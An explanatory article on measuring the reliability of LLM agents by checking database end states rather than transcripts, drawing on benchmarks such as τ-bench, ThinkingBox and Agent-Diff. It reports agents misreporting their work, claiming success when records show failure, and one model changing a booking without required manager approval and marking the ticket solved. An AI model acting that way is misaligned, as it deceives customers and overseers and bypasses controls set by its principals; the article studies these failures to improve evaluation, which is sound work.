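# Reliability Metrics for LLM Agents: Consistency, Robustness and Fault Tolerance Measured by End State

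## Agents, end states and the three parts of reliability

An LLM agent is a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that uses software tools to carry out a task. It requests an action, reads the result and decides what to request next, repeating these steps until it stops. Companies use agents to book travel, pay refunds and update customer accounts. These tasks change stored records, and whether the database holds a new reservation when the agent finishes matters more to the customer than anything the agent wrote in the chat.

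In this setting, an agent is reliable if it leaves the right records every time, even when a customer writes in fragments or the airline's booking system is slow. Testers can divide reliability into consistency, robustness and fault tolerance, and can measure each by inspecting the records at the end of the task.

### One booking, step by step

In one simple task from Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents in four lines of business, the agent receives the instruction "Book the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on 2026-01-05 for Bob." The database lists two flights from London to Paris that day. BA-200 costs 500, AA-500 costs 300, and both have ten seats left.

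The database is the agent's environment, meaning whatever the agent can read or change. The state of the environment is what the database's records contain at a given moment, which at the start is two flights and no reservations. The agent can access the database only through functions that search for flights, hold a seat, confirm a booking and show the current itinerary. Each request to one of these functions is a tool call, made up of the function's name and the details it needs, such as the two airports and the date.

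In a tidy, successful run, the agent searches, compares the two prices, holds a seat on AA-500, confirms it in Bob's name and reports back. In Gupta's tests without injected faults, the simpler of two agent designs averaged 5.4 tool calls per travel task, and any of those calls can go wrong.

The end state is the contents of the records when the agent stops. Gupta's check for this task passes if the reservation on AA-500 names Bob and its status is "confirmed". Conditions like these are called state predicates. The agent's route and closing message don't affect the result. An agent that searches three times before booking still passes, and one that holds AA-500 but never confirms it fails even if it reports success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, similarly separates the transcript (the full record of what the agent wrote and did) from the outcome. In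 its flight-booking example, the agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A run is one complete attempt, from a fresh copy of the starting records to the end state. Some papers call it a "trial" or "episode". The harness is the software that conducts runs. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a harness for business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. It resets the records before every attempt, gives the attempt its own isolated session, passes messages between the agent and a simulated user, executes the tool calls and records everything. Without isolation, Bob's reservation from the first run could still be in the database when the second began, and the second agent could pass without doing anything.

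Anthropic also uses "harness" for the code that turns a model into an agent by feeding it inputs and relaying its tool calls. A test score therefore measures the model and that code together, and the same model may score differently with different code.

### Why one success says little

Suppose the agent has booked AA-500 for Bob once, and we reset the database and run the same task again. This time the agent may pick BA-200, or stop after the hold. Models usually choose their words partly by chance, so two runs from identical starting points can diverge at the first tool call. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set this randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it, ran each task five times, and still found that outcomes varied from run to run. They point to rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the changing load on the provider's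 servers.

Consistency means getting the same correct outcome when the same task runs again under the same conditions. The gap between one success and consistent success is large even for strong models. Li and colleagues ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, twenty times each. Claude Opus 5, the best of them on single runs, succeeded in 66.50% of runs but in all twenty runs on only 47.53% of the tasks. More than a quarter of its successes therefore came on tasks that it also failed at least once, so seeing an agent complete a task once does not show that it will do so consistently.

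Suppose the next customer writes, "Bob needs to get to Paris from London on 5 January, whatever's cheapest. He's vegetarian, by the way." The wording and date format are different, and the request includes an irrelevant fact about Bob's diet, but the correct end state is the same. Robustness means keeping the success rate when the wording or the interface changes and the task does not. An interface change might be an airline renaming its "price" column "fare". A consistent agent may not be robust, since it could book the right flight in all twenty runs with one phrasing and the wrong flight in all twenty with another.

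In the last case, the agent has found AA-500 and tries to confirm it, but the booking service times out. The agent might try again, which is usually right. It might instead give up and leave Bob with a hold that will lapse, or tell him he's booked when he isn't. Fault tolerance means reaching the right end state even when tools fail, run slowly or return bad data. Bad data can be the worse problem because no error alerts the agent to it. If the search returned last week's prices, with BA-200 at 250, a careful agent would compare the two fares correctly and still book the wrong flight.

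The two conditions on Bob's reservation stay the same whether the tester repeats the task, rewords it or breaks a tool. The tester checks the same records in the same way each time, so the results are comparable.

### Where the ideas come from

Engineers who study dependability, the question of when people can justifiably trust a computing system, began to agree on terms in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, sets out those terms. It defines reliability as continuity of correct service and distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault causes an error, an error is the part of the system's state that is wrong as a result, and a failure occurs when the service itself is no longer correct. In Bob's case, the timeout is a fault, the agent's false note that the booking went through is an error,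 and the missing reservation is a failure. Fault tolerance means preventing faults from leading to failures.

In their scheme, though, fault tolerance is one of four means of achieving dependability, along with preventing, removing and forecasting faults, rather than a quality alongside reliability. Gupta treats it as something to score. This change of category seems harmless, since the score measures how well the means worked.

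Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which a success rate alone doesn't provide. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet be applied to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what range of requests an agent will meet, or under what conditions it will work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, likewise hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operation and documented evidence. End states help define failure, and for Bob's task they define it exactly, but they don't establish that his task resembles what real customers ask for.

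Rewording a task and expecting the same result is a descendant of metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses a common problem, which is that for many programs nobody can readily tell whether an output is right. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, checking that the answer is the shortest path is impractical. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. A tester can therefore run the program in both directions and, without knowing the correct answer, conclude that it has a bug if the distances differ.

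Gupta adapts this to agents as the action metamorphic relation, which pairs a change to the task description with a rule for how the correct end state should change. Usually, the correct end state stays the same. The original method makes up for a missing right answer, but Bob's task already has a known one. The relation is useful here because a tester can write many versions of the request and grade them all with the existing check.

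*Chaos engineering*, the practice of breaking parts of a system on purpose to test it, comes from Netflix. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (2025) traces the early practice to a suite of programs that the company described publicly in 2011. One of them, Chaos Monkey, switched off parts of the live service to test whether the rest would keep working. In *Automating chaos experiments in production*, Basiri and Hochstein (2019) explain that engineers build in retries, time limits and fallbacks, but it is hard to know whether these will work until a component has problems. Their experiments therefore ran on the live system, with real users. Gupta injects faults into simulated tools, which doesn't affect real customers but provides weaker evidence about any actual airline.

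*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced repeated runs to agent testing. Its agents served simulated retail and airline customers, and at the end of each conversation the harness compared the database with a goal state recorded in advance. The paper also proposed pass^k, a score that credits an agent only when all k repeated runs succeed. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) divided reliability into consistency and robustness, and put tool failures under robustness.

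*ReliabilityBench* appeared in January 2026, though its title page is dated 2025. It treated faults as a separate category, varied all three conditions in one experiment, and used a combined measure that Gupta calls the reliability surface. In Gupta's comparison, none of six earlier benchmarks had covered more than one of the three. The paper was new in combining components that, as Gupta acknowledges, all came from earlier work.

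### Four parts, or six

Rabanser and colleagues instead divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They arrived at these by looking at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries treat reliability. They count fault tolerance as one of three kinds of robustness, alongside robustness to rewording and to changes in the environment, such as renamed fields.

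The label itself matters little, but it is useful to keep faults separate because a single robustness average would hide differences between the effects of faults and rewording. Rabanser and colleagues found that most of their 15 models scored near the ceiling when tools failed, but the same models varied considerably in how well they handled rewording. Gupta instead reports larger losses from faults than from rewording. It is unclear which pattern holds more widely.

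The two approaches define "consistency" slightly differently. Rabanser and colleagues want a measure that is independent of how capable the agent is, so their outcome score rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success. An agent that fails Bob's task five times out of five gets full marks on their score but zero on τ-bench's. Their measure also covers whether the agent follows similar steps and has similar costs each time, which matters to an auditor or a budget holder but can't be seen in Bob's reservation.

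Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell its good work from its bad. Rabanser and colleagues had the agent rate its own confidence after each run and compared the ratings with the results. In one of their illustrations, a team lets a code-reviewing agent block changes whenever its confidence exceeds 85%, then discovers that the warnings it gives with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time. When an agent botches one booking in ten, a human can check just those bookings if the agent reports low confidence on them, but has to check every booking if its confidence is always the same.

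Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks its rules and how much damage follows. They describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a reference number unprompted. The caller is genuine and the records are correct, but someone who guessed a reference number could get through the same way. To catch such cases, they have a second language model read the whole transcript and grade any violation by severity. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. Pan and colleagues add two more parts, recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure) and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the system over time).

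These additions are worth having, but they need evidence that the end state doesn't contain. Measuring predictability requires a statement of confidence, which the reservations table doesn't record. Safety can be only partly scored from the records, because they show a wrong refund but not a skipped identity check. A tester can score consistency, robustness and fault tolerance from the records alone, using a fixed check that always gives the same verdict on the same records. A language model acting as judge may not give the same verdict each time, and Rabanser and colleagues list their use of one among the limitations of their study.

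Checking only the end state can miss improper steps along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge in τ-bench that an agent can process a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the store's policy requires, and still pass. Likewise, an agent that looked through another passenger's file before booking AA-500 would satisfy both conditions on Bob's reservation.

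## How two end states are compared

The harness grades a run with a rule that turns the agent's end state into a pass or a fail. Different rules can grade the same end state differently. For example, a check of only Bob's reservation on AA-500 passes an agent that also bought him a seat on BA-200, but a check of the whole database fails it.

### A task and its verifier

Gupta defines a task as four things, written (d, S₀, T, v). The description d is the request, here the sentence asking for the cheapest flight from London to Paris. S₀ is the initial state, with two flights and no reservations. T is the set of tools that the agent may call. The verifier v is a function that takes the initial state and the end state, S₁, and returns 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it didn't:

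v(S₀, S₁) ∈ {0, 1}

The transcript doesn't appear in this formula, so two runs that start and finish with the same records must get the same verdict.

The check also uses the initial state, because some conditions concern what changed. A tester can check "Bob has a confirmed reservation on AA-500" from the end state S₁ alone, but needs both states to check "nobody else's reservation changed."

A verdict of 0 or 1 gives no credit for partial success. Li and colleagues calculate theirs by multiplying the results of all the checks on a task, each of which is 0 or 1, so a single failed check makes the verdict 0. This suits bookings, since a passenger with the right flight under the wrong name can't board.

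### When two end states count as the same

Under end-state equivalence, two runs have the same outcome if their end states agree in everything that matters to the task. To make this exact, a tester can write a function n that keeps only the parts of a state that matter and puts them in a standard form. Two end states S and S′ are then equivalent when n(S) = n(S′). For Bob, n might return every reservation with its passenger and status, sorted by flight.

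A rule built this way is an equivalence relation. Every state is equivalent to itself. If S is equivalent to S′, then S′ is equivalent to S, and if S′ is also equivalent to S″, then S is equivalent to S″. The tester can therefore sort all possible end states into groups that don't overlap and give each group one verdict.

A looser rule of "close enough" is not transitive. Suppose meeting times within five minutes of each other count as the same. Then 09:00 matches 09:04, and 09:04 matches 09:08, but 09:00 doesn't match 09:08. A meeting at 09:08 would pass if the tester compared it with 09:04 but fail if the tester compared it with 09:00, even though the rule treats those two times as the same.

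Comparing end states allows agents to pass by different routes. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an account of the harness and tasks that Li and colleagues used, contrasts this approach with a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order: get the hotel booking, get the customer's profile, modify the booking, and update the support ticket. Such a test fails an agent that opens the ticket first, skips the profile because it doesn't need it, or repeats a lookup after a brief error, even though the agent could leave exactly the right records in each case.

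The rule also gives credit for different wording, both in the customer's request and in the agent's replies.

Gupta's formula for comparing an original task with a reworded one is weaker than this, because it requires only that the verifier return the same value for both end states. A run that books nothing and a run that books only BA-200 therefore count as equivalent, since both fail. This doesn't affect the success rate, but a tester who wanted to know whether an agent makes the same mistake each time would need to compare the records themselves. The formula also carries over any gap in the verifier, so if the verifier passes a run with an extra booking, that run counts as equivalent to a clean one.

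### Three ways to write the check

The simplest check is a list of state predicates, such as Gupta's two conditions on Bob's reservation. Predicates are quick to write and can allow for several right answers, since "Bob has a confirmed seat on some flight costing 300" is just as easy to test. However, nothing outside the listed conditions affects the verdict.

In the second method, the tester compares the whole end state with a golden state, a copy of the database as it should look after a correct run. In an example from one of Gupta's scheduling tasks, the calendar starts empty, the request is to book a meeting about "Review" at 09:00 on 1 January 2026, and the expected end state is a calendar with that single entry.

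Testers usually produce a golden state by starting from a fresh copy of the initial records and carrying out the correct changes. They can then compare databases of any size with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and different data almost never does. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Put the end state and the golden state into the same standard form.
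2. Compute a hash of each.
3. Pass the run if the two hashes are equal.
4. If they differ, go through both databases field by field and list the differences.

The fourth step lists the differences for people to read. A hash shows that two databases differ but not where or by how much, and a single wrong letter changes the hash as completely as an empty table does. In the ThinkingBox harness, the list separates wrong values in expected records, missing records, and extra effects such as duplicates or changes to unrelated records.

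The third method checks the changes made during a run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested agents on replicas of Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. Its harness copies every table before and after the run and sorts the differences into added, deleted and updated rows. An updated row has the same key but at least one new value. Each required change is defined by its type, the table, conditions on the fields, and how many rows should match.

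One of their tasks asks the agent to delete a misfiled copy of a document and, if the properly filed copy mentions Argentina, add a tag to it. The check requires a deletion of the first file and an update to the second. It also forbids everything else: any change that no requirement covers, and that isn't in a field the testers chose to ignore, brings the score for the task to zero. In symbols, with Δ for the set of changes found and C for the changes that the requirements or ignored fields account for, a run is clean only if

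Δ \ C = ∅

meaning that nothing is left over once the tester has crossed off every change in C. A run passes if it is clean and meets all the requirements. Pysklo and colleagues also report a score with partial credit, and the same rule governs it. An agent that makes eight of ten required changes but deletes something it shouldn't gets zero out of ten.

Every run of a task starts from the same records, so a golden state amounts to a change list with every value filled in. A change list is more flexible because its author can leave some values open, for instance by accepting any text that contains a given phrase. In Bob's case, the list would require one new reservation for him on AA-500 with the status "confirmed", and allow no other change.

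The method's strength comes from its rule against other changes. A check that listed only forbidden changes and allowed the rest would catch only the damage its designers had thought of in advance.

### Removing differences that don't matter

Two correct runs often leave databases that aren't identical, so the tester has to normalise the databases before comparing them. This means removing or standardising whatever can vary without making the outcome wrong.

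Generated identifiers are one such difference. The airline's system might number Bob's reservation R-1041 in one run and R-1042 in the next. Resetting the counter before each run doesn't always prevent this, because an agent may use up a number by holding and releasing another seat before booking Bob's.

A tester can sort the reservations by their other contents and rename them in order, so that R-1042 becomes "reservation 1" wherever it appears. Leaving reservation numbers out of the comparison is easier but less safe, because other records may refer to them. If a payment record points to R-1042 and the tester deletes reservation numbers everywhere, a payment attached to the wrong reservation looks the same as one attached to the right one.

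Timestamps also vary, since two agents rarely write a record in the same second. Pysklo and colleagues ignore fields such as "updated_at", after reviewing each task's list of ignored fields by hand. Li and colleagues also give each task a fixed date and time, so a payment deadline counted from "today" is the same on every run. The tester still has to compare dates that are part of the task, because booking the right flight on the wrong day is a failure.

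The order of rows in a database table usually doesn't matter, but exporting the same rows in a different order produces different text and therefore a different hash. Sorting the rows before hashing solves this, except when their order matters, as with the stops on a route.

Free text is harder to normalise than any of these. In one of Microsoft's examples, a hotel guest wants a quiet room, and the booking's list of special requests must contain "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". Unless the booking tool offers that phrase as a fixed option, an agent that recorded "quiet room, far from the lifts" would fail even though it served the guest just as well. A test author can avoid this by searching for a key phrase, making the tool accept only set options, or using a different kind of grader for that field.

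Mistakes in normalisation can distort a reliability score, because wrong runs pass if the tester removes too much and correct runs fail if the tester removes too little. In the second case, an agent that does the same right thing every time may appear inconsistent because the reservation numbers changed.

### Five end states for Bob

The table shows how five possible end states of Bob's task are graded. The golden state contains one reservation, numbered R-1041, for Bob on AA-500 with the status "confirmed". The change list is the one above, with the reservation number as an ignored field. The last column shows the result from a grader that reads only the agent's closing message, which is "Bob is booked on AA-500." in all five runs.

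| End state | State predicates | Golden state, before normalising | Golden state, after normalising | Change list | Closing message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct booking, number R-1041 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Correct booking, plus an unwanted booking on BA-200 | **pass** | fail | fail | fail | **pass** |
| AA-500 held but never confirmed | fail | fail | fail | fail | **pass** |
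| Correct booking, number R-1042 | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| No change to the records | fail | fail | fail | fail | **pass** |

The verdicts in bold are wrong. The message grader passes every run, including the one in which the agent did nothing. It would do better if the agents were honest, because an agent that wrote "I've held a seat on AA-500" would rightly fail. But the agent that bought two tickets could still pass by truthfully reporting the first and leaving out the second.

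Gupta's published predicates classify four of the five states correctly but wrongly accept the unwanted booking. The reservation on AA-500 names Bob and has the right status, so both conditions hold, even though Bob pays 800 for a trip that should have cost 300. A third condition, that Bob has exactly one reservation, would catch this case, but an agent that bought the extra seat in another customer's name would still pass. The tester could keep adding conditions or forbid all other changes at once, as the golden state and the change list do.

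The way records are organised can also hide errors. Gupta's predicates look up reservations by flight, which suggests that the records hold only one reservation per flight. If so, a second booking of AA-500 would overwrite the first, and no check on the end state could find the duplicate. Such duplicates can arise when the airline's reply is lost and the agent tries again, so a tester who wants to count them needs a table with one row for each booking.

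The fourth row shows why the check should include normalisation. Without it, comparison with the golden state wrongly fails a correct booking. Once the states are normalised, this comparison agrees with the change list in all five rows.

### How four benchmarks check states

In *τ-bench*, the final database must be identical to a goal database, and the agent's messages must contain certain pieces of text. Yao and colleagues multiply the two results, so a run must meet both conditions to pass. In one retail task, the simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The store allows either the return or the exchange, but not both, so she wants whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts.

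The run passes if the agent's only change to the database is to return the bottle for a refund to her credit card, and if "54.04" and "41.64" appear somewhere in its replies. Looking up her order several times doesn't affect the result. The text search is fast and always gives the same result for the same replies, but it's crude, because an agent that attached the two amounts to the wrong options would still pass.

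Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench checks only the target state, not whether anything unrelated changed. This contradicts the description by Yao and colleagues, in which the final database has to be identical to the goal, so a stray change to another customer's order would fail the run.

The criticism applies better to part of the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which the customer can also act. In its telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone with its own records, and the agent must talk them through repairs. A small task consists of three functions. One creates the problem by turning on airplane mode, one solves it by turning airplane mode off, and one asserts the result, such as a service status of "connected". A program confirms that the assertions hold after all the solution steps and that the task remains unsolved until then, so an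 agent can't pass by doing nothing.

In the telecom tasks, though, success depends only on these assertions. An agent that restored the connection but also turned on unwanted roaming would pass unless an assertion covered roaming.

When a golden state is built with the benchmark's own tools, a bug in those tools can make it wrong. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run tests from the UK AI Security Institute, has a version of τ²-bench called *Tau2*, which includes banking tasks added in a later revision of the benchmark. For most of these tasks, a program produces the expected database by replaying the required actions. In the original code, one tool was meant to file reports of wrong interest payments, but the table for them was never declared, so the reports silently disappeared.

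Inspect Evals added the table and states that this does not affect scoring, because the same code builds both databases. That is true for an agent that files the report. In the original version, however, filing the report did not change the database, so only a separate check on the required actions could have distinguished an agent that filed it from one that never did.

*AppWorld*, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, uses predicates. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models, used the benchmark and describes how agents write code to operate simplified versions of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Amazon. The 750 tasks take an average of 9.8 calls to the apps. Each task has several hand-written assertions, and the final database must satisfy all of them. Li and colleagues add that these tests accept alternative solutions and detect collateral changes, which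 are changes the task didn't call for. AppWorld's check is therefore closer to a change list than to the two conditions on Bob's reservation.

The ThinkingBox tasks rely most heavily on golden states. In all 507, Li and colleagues compare the hash of the end state with that of a golden state. In 30 of them, 15 in travel and 15 in a bank's internal IT support, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final response. In the quiet-room task, the hash comparison covers the guest's request and the closed support ticket. A language model then judges whether the agent told the guest that the room is subject to availability, which the agent could phrase in many ways.

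Li and colleagues added such questions only where an essential part of the task does not show up in the records. Adding them to every task would have made the verdicts less repeatable. They acknowledge that in the other 477 tasks, an agent could make the right changes, misreport them to the customer and still pass.

### What the records leave out

A check on the end state can only use what the records contain, and four kinds of thing are often missing from them.

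Comparing end states misses information given to the user. Mei Davis's two amounts exist only in the conversation, as would a confidential detail about a partner hotel if the agent disclosed it. This matters most when the agent should refuse a request. If a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the correct end state may be identical to the initial state. An agent that politely explained the rule and one that crashed before replying would both match it.

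Comparing end states also ignores the order of actions. An agent that asks for confirmation and then cancels a booking leaves the same reservations table as one that cancels first and asks afterwards, even though the second agent gave the customer no chance to refuse.

Comparing end states also misses temporary harm. Suppose an agent cancels Bob's seat by mistake, notices, and books it again. The end state is correct, and the change list doesn't show the mistake because it compares only the beginning with the end. On a real airline, someone else could have taken the seat in the meantime. Similarly, if the agent takes a large payment from the wrong account and returns it a minute later, neither comparison shows the error, even if the account's owner missed the rent because of it.

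An agent can't undo messages it sends to the outside world. If it books BA-200 for Bob, cancels it and books AA-500, he may receive three emails, while the reservations table may show only the last booking. A test can check these emails only if it stores them. AppWorld includes a simulated Gmail, so it records each email the agent sends. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as internal side effects of the services and leave them out of the evaluation. This omission matters for calendar tasks, because a mistaken invitation can send people to a meeting that no longer exists.

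The remedy in each case is to log the event and treat the log as part of the state. Barres and colleagues formally define a global state that combines the world state (the agent's and customer's databases) with a history of every action, message and tool result. A tester can then require that the history contain a confirmation before the cancellation, or that it contain no payment from the wrong account.

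The tester needs to check the log against specific conditions and use a full comparison only for the rest of the end state. Requiring the log to match a reference copy would fail an agent that reached the same booking by a different route, which would bring back the fixed sequence of tool calls that end-state equivalence was meant to avoid. A program can easily check some conditions, such as the order of two tool calls, but a person or a language model has to decide others, such as whether "sure, I guess" counts as consent.

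### The cost of a single golden state

A single golden state is fair only if the task has one right outcome. Suppose AA-500 and a third flight, at a different hour, both cost 300. Booking either would satisfy the request, but an agent that booked the flight not in the golden state would be marked as a failure.

Benchmark authors avoid this problem by writing instructions that leave the simulated customer no choice. Yao and colleagues found that if they didn't specify a payment method, the customer might name a different one on each run, which changed the final database. They therefore wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and tightened the wording, repeating this until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times with one model and checked every task on which it rarely or never succeeded. They describe this as trading slow, careful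 work on the tasks for fast, objective grading.

Li and colleagues revised or removed cases in which the company's policy supported conflicting outcomes. They note that this excludes any workflow with several defensible resolutions.

Because of that exclusion, the scores don't show how well agents handle requests with more than one acceptable outcome. Much of customer service involves such requests, such as whether to offer a late guest a refund or a voucher, or which of two acceptable flights to propose. Agents may do better on them, because more outcomes are acceptable, or worse, because the requests require judgement.

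It also can't show whether an agent is consistent when several answers are right. An agent that offered one guest a refund and another guest with the same complaint a voucher might satisfy the policy both times but seem unfair to the second guest.

Testers can keep such tasks by storing several golden states and passing a run that matches any of them, but the number of states grows quickly. Two acceptable flights and three acceptable payment methods already require six. A change list handles the same case in one entry, which requires one added reservation for Bob at a price of 300, with any of his payment methods, and no other changes.

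Someone has to write these conditions correctly for every task. A condition that is too loose passes bad runs, as Gupta's two predicates do, and one that is too strict fails good runs, as a single golden state does. Pysklo and colleagues had language models draft the requests and conditions, and human reviewers checked them.

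## Evidence from grading the same runs in different ways

Checking end states takes more work than reading an agent's last message, because someone has to build a database that resets and write down the right result for every task. Several studies test whether this work changes the verdicts by grading stored runs a second time with another method. The messages, tool calls and records are the same both times, so any disagreement comes from the graders.

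### Failed runs that look finished

Li and colleagues re-graded 121,680 stored ThinkingBox runs by 12 models to find out how many of the runs that failed the state check would have passed a simpler one. About two-thirds of the runs (79,853) had failed the state check.

A run passes the simplest check if the agent's last message isn't empty, includes the marker that closes a conversation, and contains no question. Li and colleagues then added two conditions, one at a time.

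| Simpler check | Failed runs that it would pass | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ending | 67,763 | 84.86% |
| Clean ending, and at least one tool call that changes records | 64,586 | 80.88% |
| Both of these, and no explicit error in the last tool reply | 53,697 | 67.24% |

The comparison covers only failures, so it doesn't show how many successful runs the strictest simple check approved. But even if that check approved all 41,827 runs that passed the state check, at least 56% of the runs it approved would be failures. This percentage depends on the mix of models and would be lower for stronger agents.

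In 77.61% of the failed runs, a required record was present but had a wrong value. Extra records or effects appeared in 43.30%, and required ones were missing in 25.36%. These percentages total more than 100% because one run can fail in several ways.

An agent can fail a task and still report success. In one run, an employee of a fictional bank asked for write access to an internal program that he could only read. The agent confirmed that his job entitled him to write access and tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because he already had some level of access. The agent should have revoked the old access, granted the new level and recorded the change in a support ticket. Instead, it told him, "I've updated your access accordingly." The state check found that both the new access record and the ticket were missing. Of the three simpler checks, only the one that looks for an error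 in the last tool reply would have caught this failure.

An agent can also fail by doing exactly what the customer asked. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller the change was done. The state check marks these attempts as failures because the booking is unchanged in the correct end state.

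These results are good evidence against trusting simple signs of completion, but they don't show that the state check is right. Li and colleagues started from runs that the check had failed, so they couldn't find bad runs that it had passed. They also took its verdicts as correct, so they couldn't find good runs that it had failed by mistake. One model, Kimi-K3, passed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, which gives some reassurance on the second point because it shows that agents can reach nearly all the golden states. But a golden state that agents can reach may still exclude other acceptable outcomes.

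The simpler checks are also weak opponents. None of them reads the conversation for meaning, as a language model acting as judge would.

### Language models as judges

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested such judges on "false success", the paper's term for an agent saying it has finished when the records show it hasn't. The runs were 9,876 conversations by eight models, taken from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The benchmark had graded 1,730 of them as failures.

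Advani sorted the failures by searching the agents' closing messages for set phrases. In 616 the agent claimed success, in 753 it handed the customer over or said it couldn't finish, and 361 were unclear. People who read a sample of 200 agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often argued in its written reasoning that an action must have worked when it could have checked.

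False successes made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can look at the phone and see whether the repair worked. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but the explanation is only a guess because it rests on a single domain of that kind, with 15 cases.

Five language models then judged whether the agent had completed the task in 295 of the conversations, and gave their confidence in each judgement. Advani varied the instructions, for example by removing the agent's closing message or telling the judge to work through a checklist. The judges were scored by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

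The best result was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task specification, so a lack of information doesn't seem to be the main problem. The agents' confident wording may be the problem, because when Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges were consistently more suspicious of the agents that had admitted failing. A judge that recognised both as failures would have scored about 0.5 on this comparison, but these judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30.

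Advani reports a similar weakness on AppWorld, but the result is weak evidence about whether judges can detect failure. AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Of the 1,879 runs that had such an entry and failed the state check, the agent had written "success" in 75.8%, and the best judge scored 0.54 at telling these runs from those marked "fail". Because all the runs had failed, a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" each time and scored about 0.5.

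A much simpler program did better on τ²-bench. It counts words and word pairs in conversations that the state check has already graded, and learns which ones go with false success. It scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen, but about 0.7 or below when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A company could use such a program to choose which conversations to review, but would still need state checks to label the training examples.

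Advani also writes that reviewing the 10% of runs that look most suspicious would catch 72% of false successes with this program and 13% with the best judge. This exaggerates the program's advantage because the two were tested on different proportions of false successes. The precision figures in the same table imply that false successes made up about 7% of the program's test set and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, so it gives a fairer comparison, with 0.83 for the program and 0.64 for the judge.

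AUROC measures how well a judge ranks runs, not how often its verdict matches the state check's. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. If the benchmark wrongly failed some correct runs, it also lowered the scores of judges that correctly called those runs complete.

### Errors in the answer key

Small differences in what an agent changes can decide its grade. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) separated steps that change records from steps that don't in τ-bench runs. Each additional deviation in a record-changing step reduced the odds of success by up to 92% in airline tasks and up to 96% in retail tasks. If the golden state contains a wrong change, an agent that acts correctly deviates from it and is penalized in the same way.

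τ-bench's 50 airline tasks contain errors of this sort. Rabanser and colleagues base their main results on a cleaned set, and Princeton's *Benchmark*, the web page that describes it, links to *SABER*. Among the tasks that they dropped were some that referred to dates already past, which made the requested action impossible. They computed every metric afresh on the tasks that remained.

Bad tasks affect different reliability scores in different ways. Suppose 10 of 50 tasks are impossible. No agent can succeed in every run on more than 80% of the tasks, so pass^k is too low. The same ten tasks raise the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, because failing a task in every run counts as consistent. Their robustness score divides the success rate under altered conditions by the normal success rate. Impossible tasks add no successes to either rate, so the ratio stays the same.

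In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found further flaws in τ-bench while reading 131 airline runs that had passed. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer. In some cases a written condition accepted an alternative solution, but the database comparison failed any run that changed the database. They describe such cases as few, but passing runs give little evidence of how often the benchmark fails correct ones.

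### Passing by doing nothing

When the right answer to a request is a refusal, an agent may reach the correct end state by doing nothing. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulated customer sometimes agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message. Some of these runs passed even though the agent never had a chance to act.

Such tasks can badly distort reliability scores. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so it passes all k runs. It also appears fault-tolerant, because a complete failure of the booking system prevents any changes and leaves the records exactly as the task requires.

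Li and colleagues required the check for every ThinkingBox task to fail a run that does nothing. A task that calls for a refusal can still meet this rule if company policy requires the agent to record the request in a support ticket.

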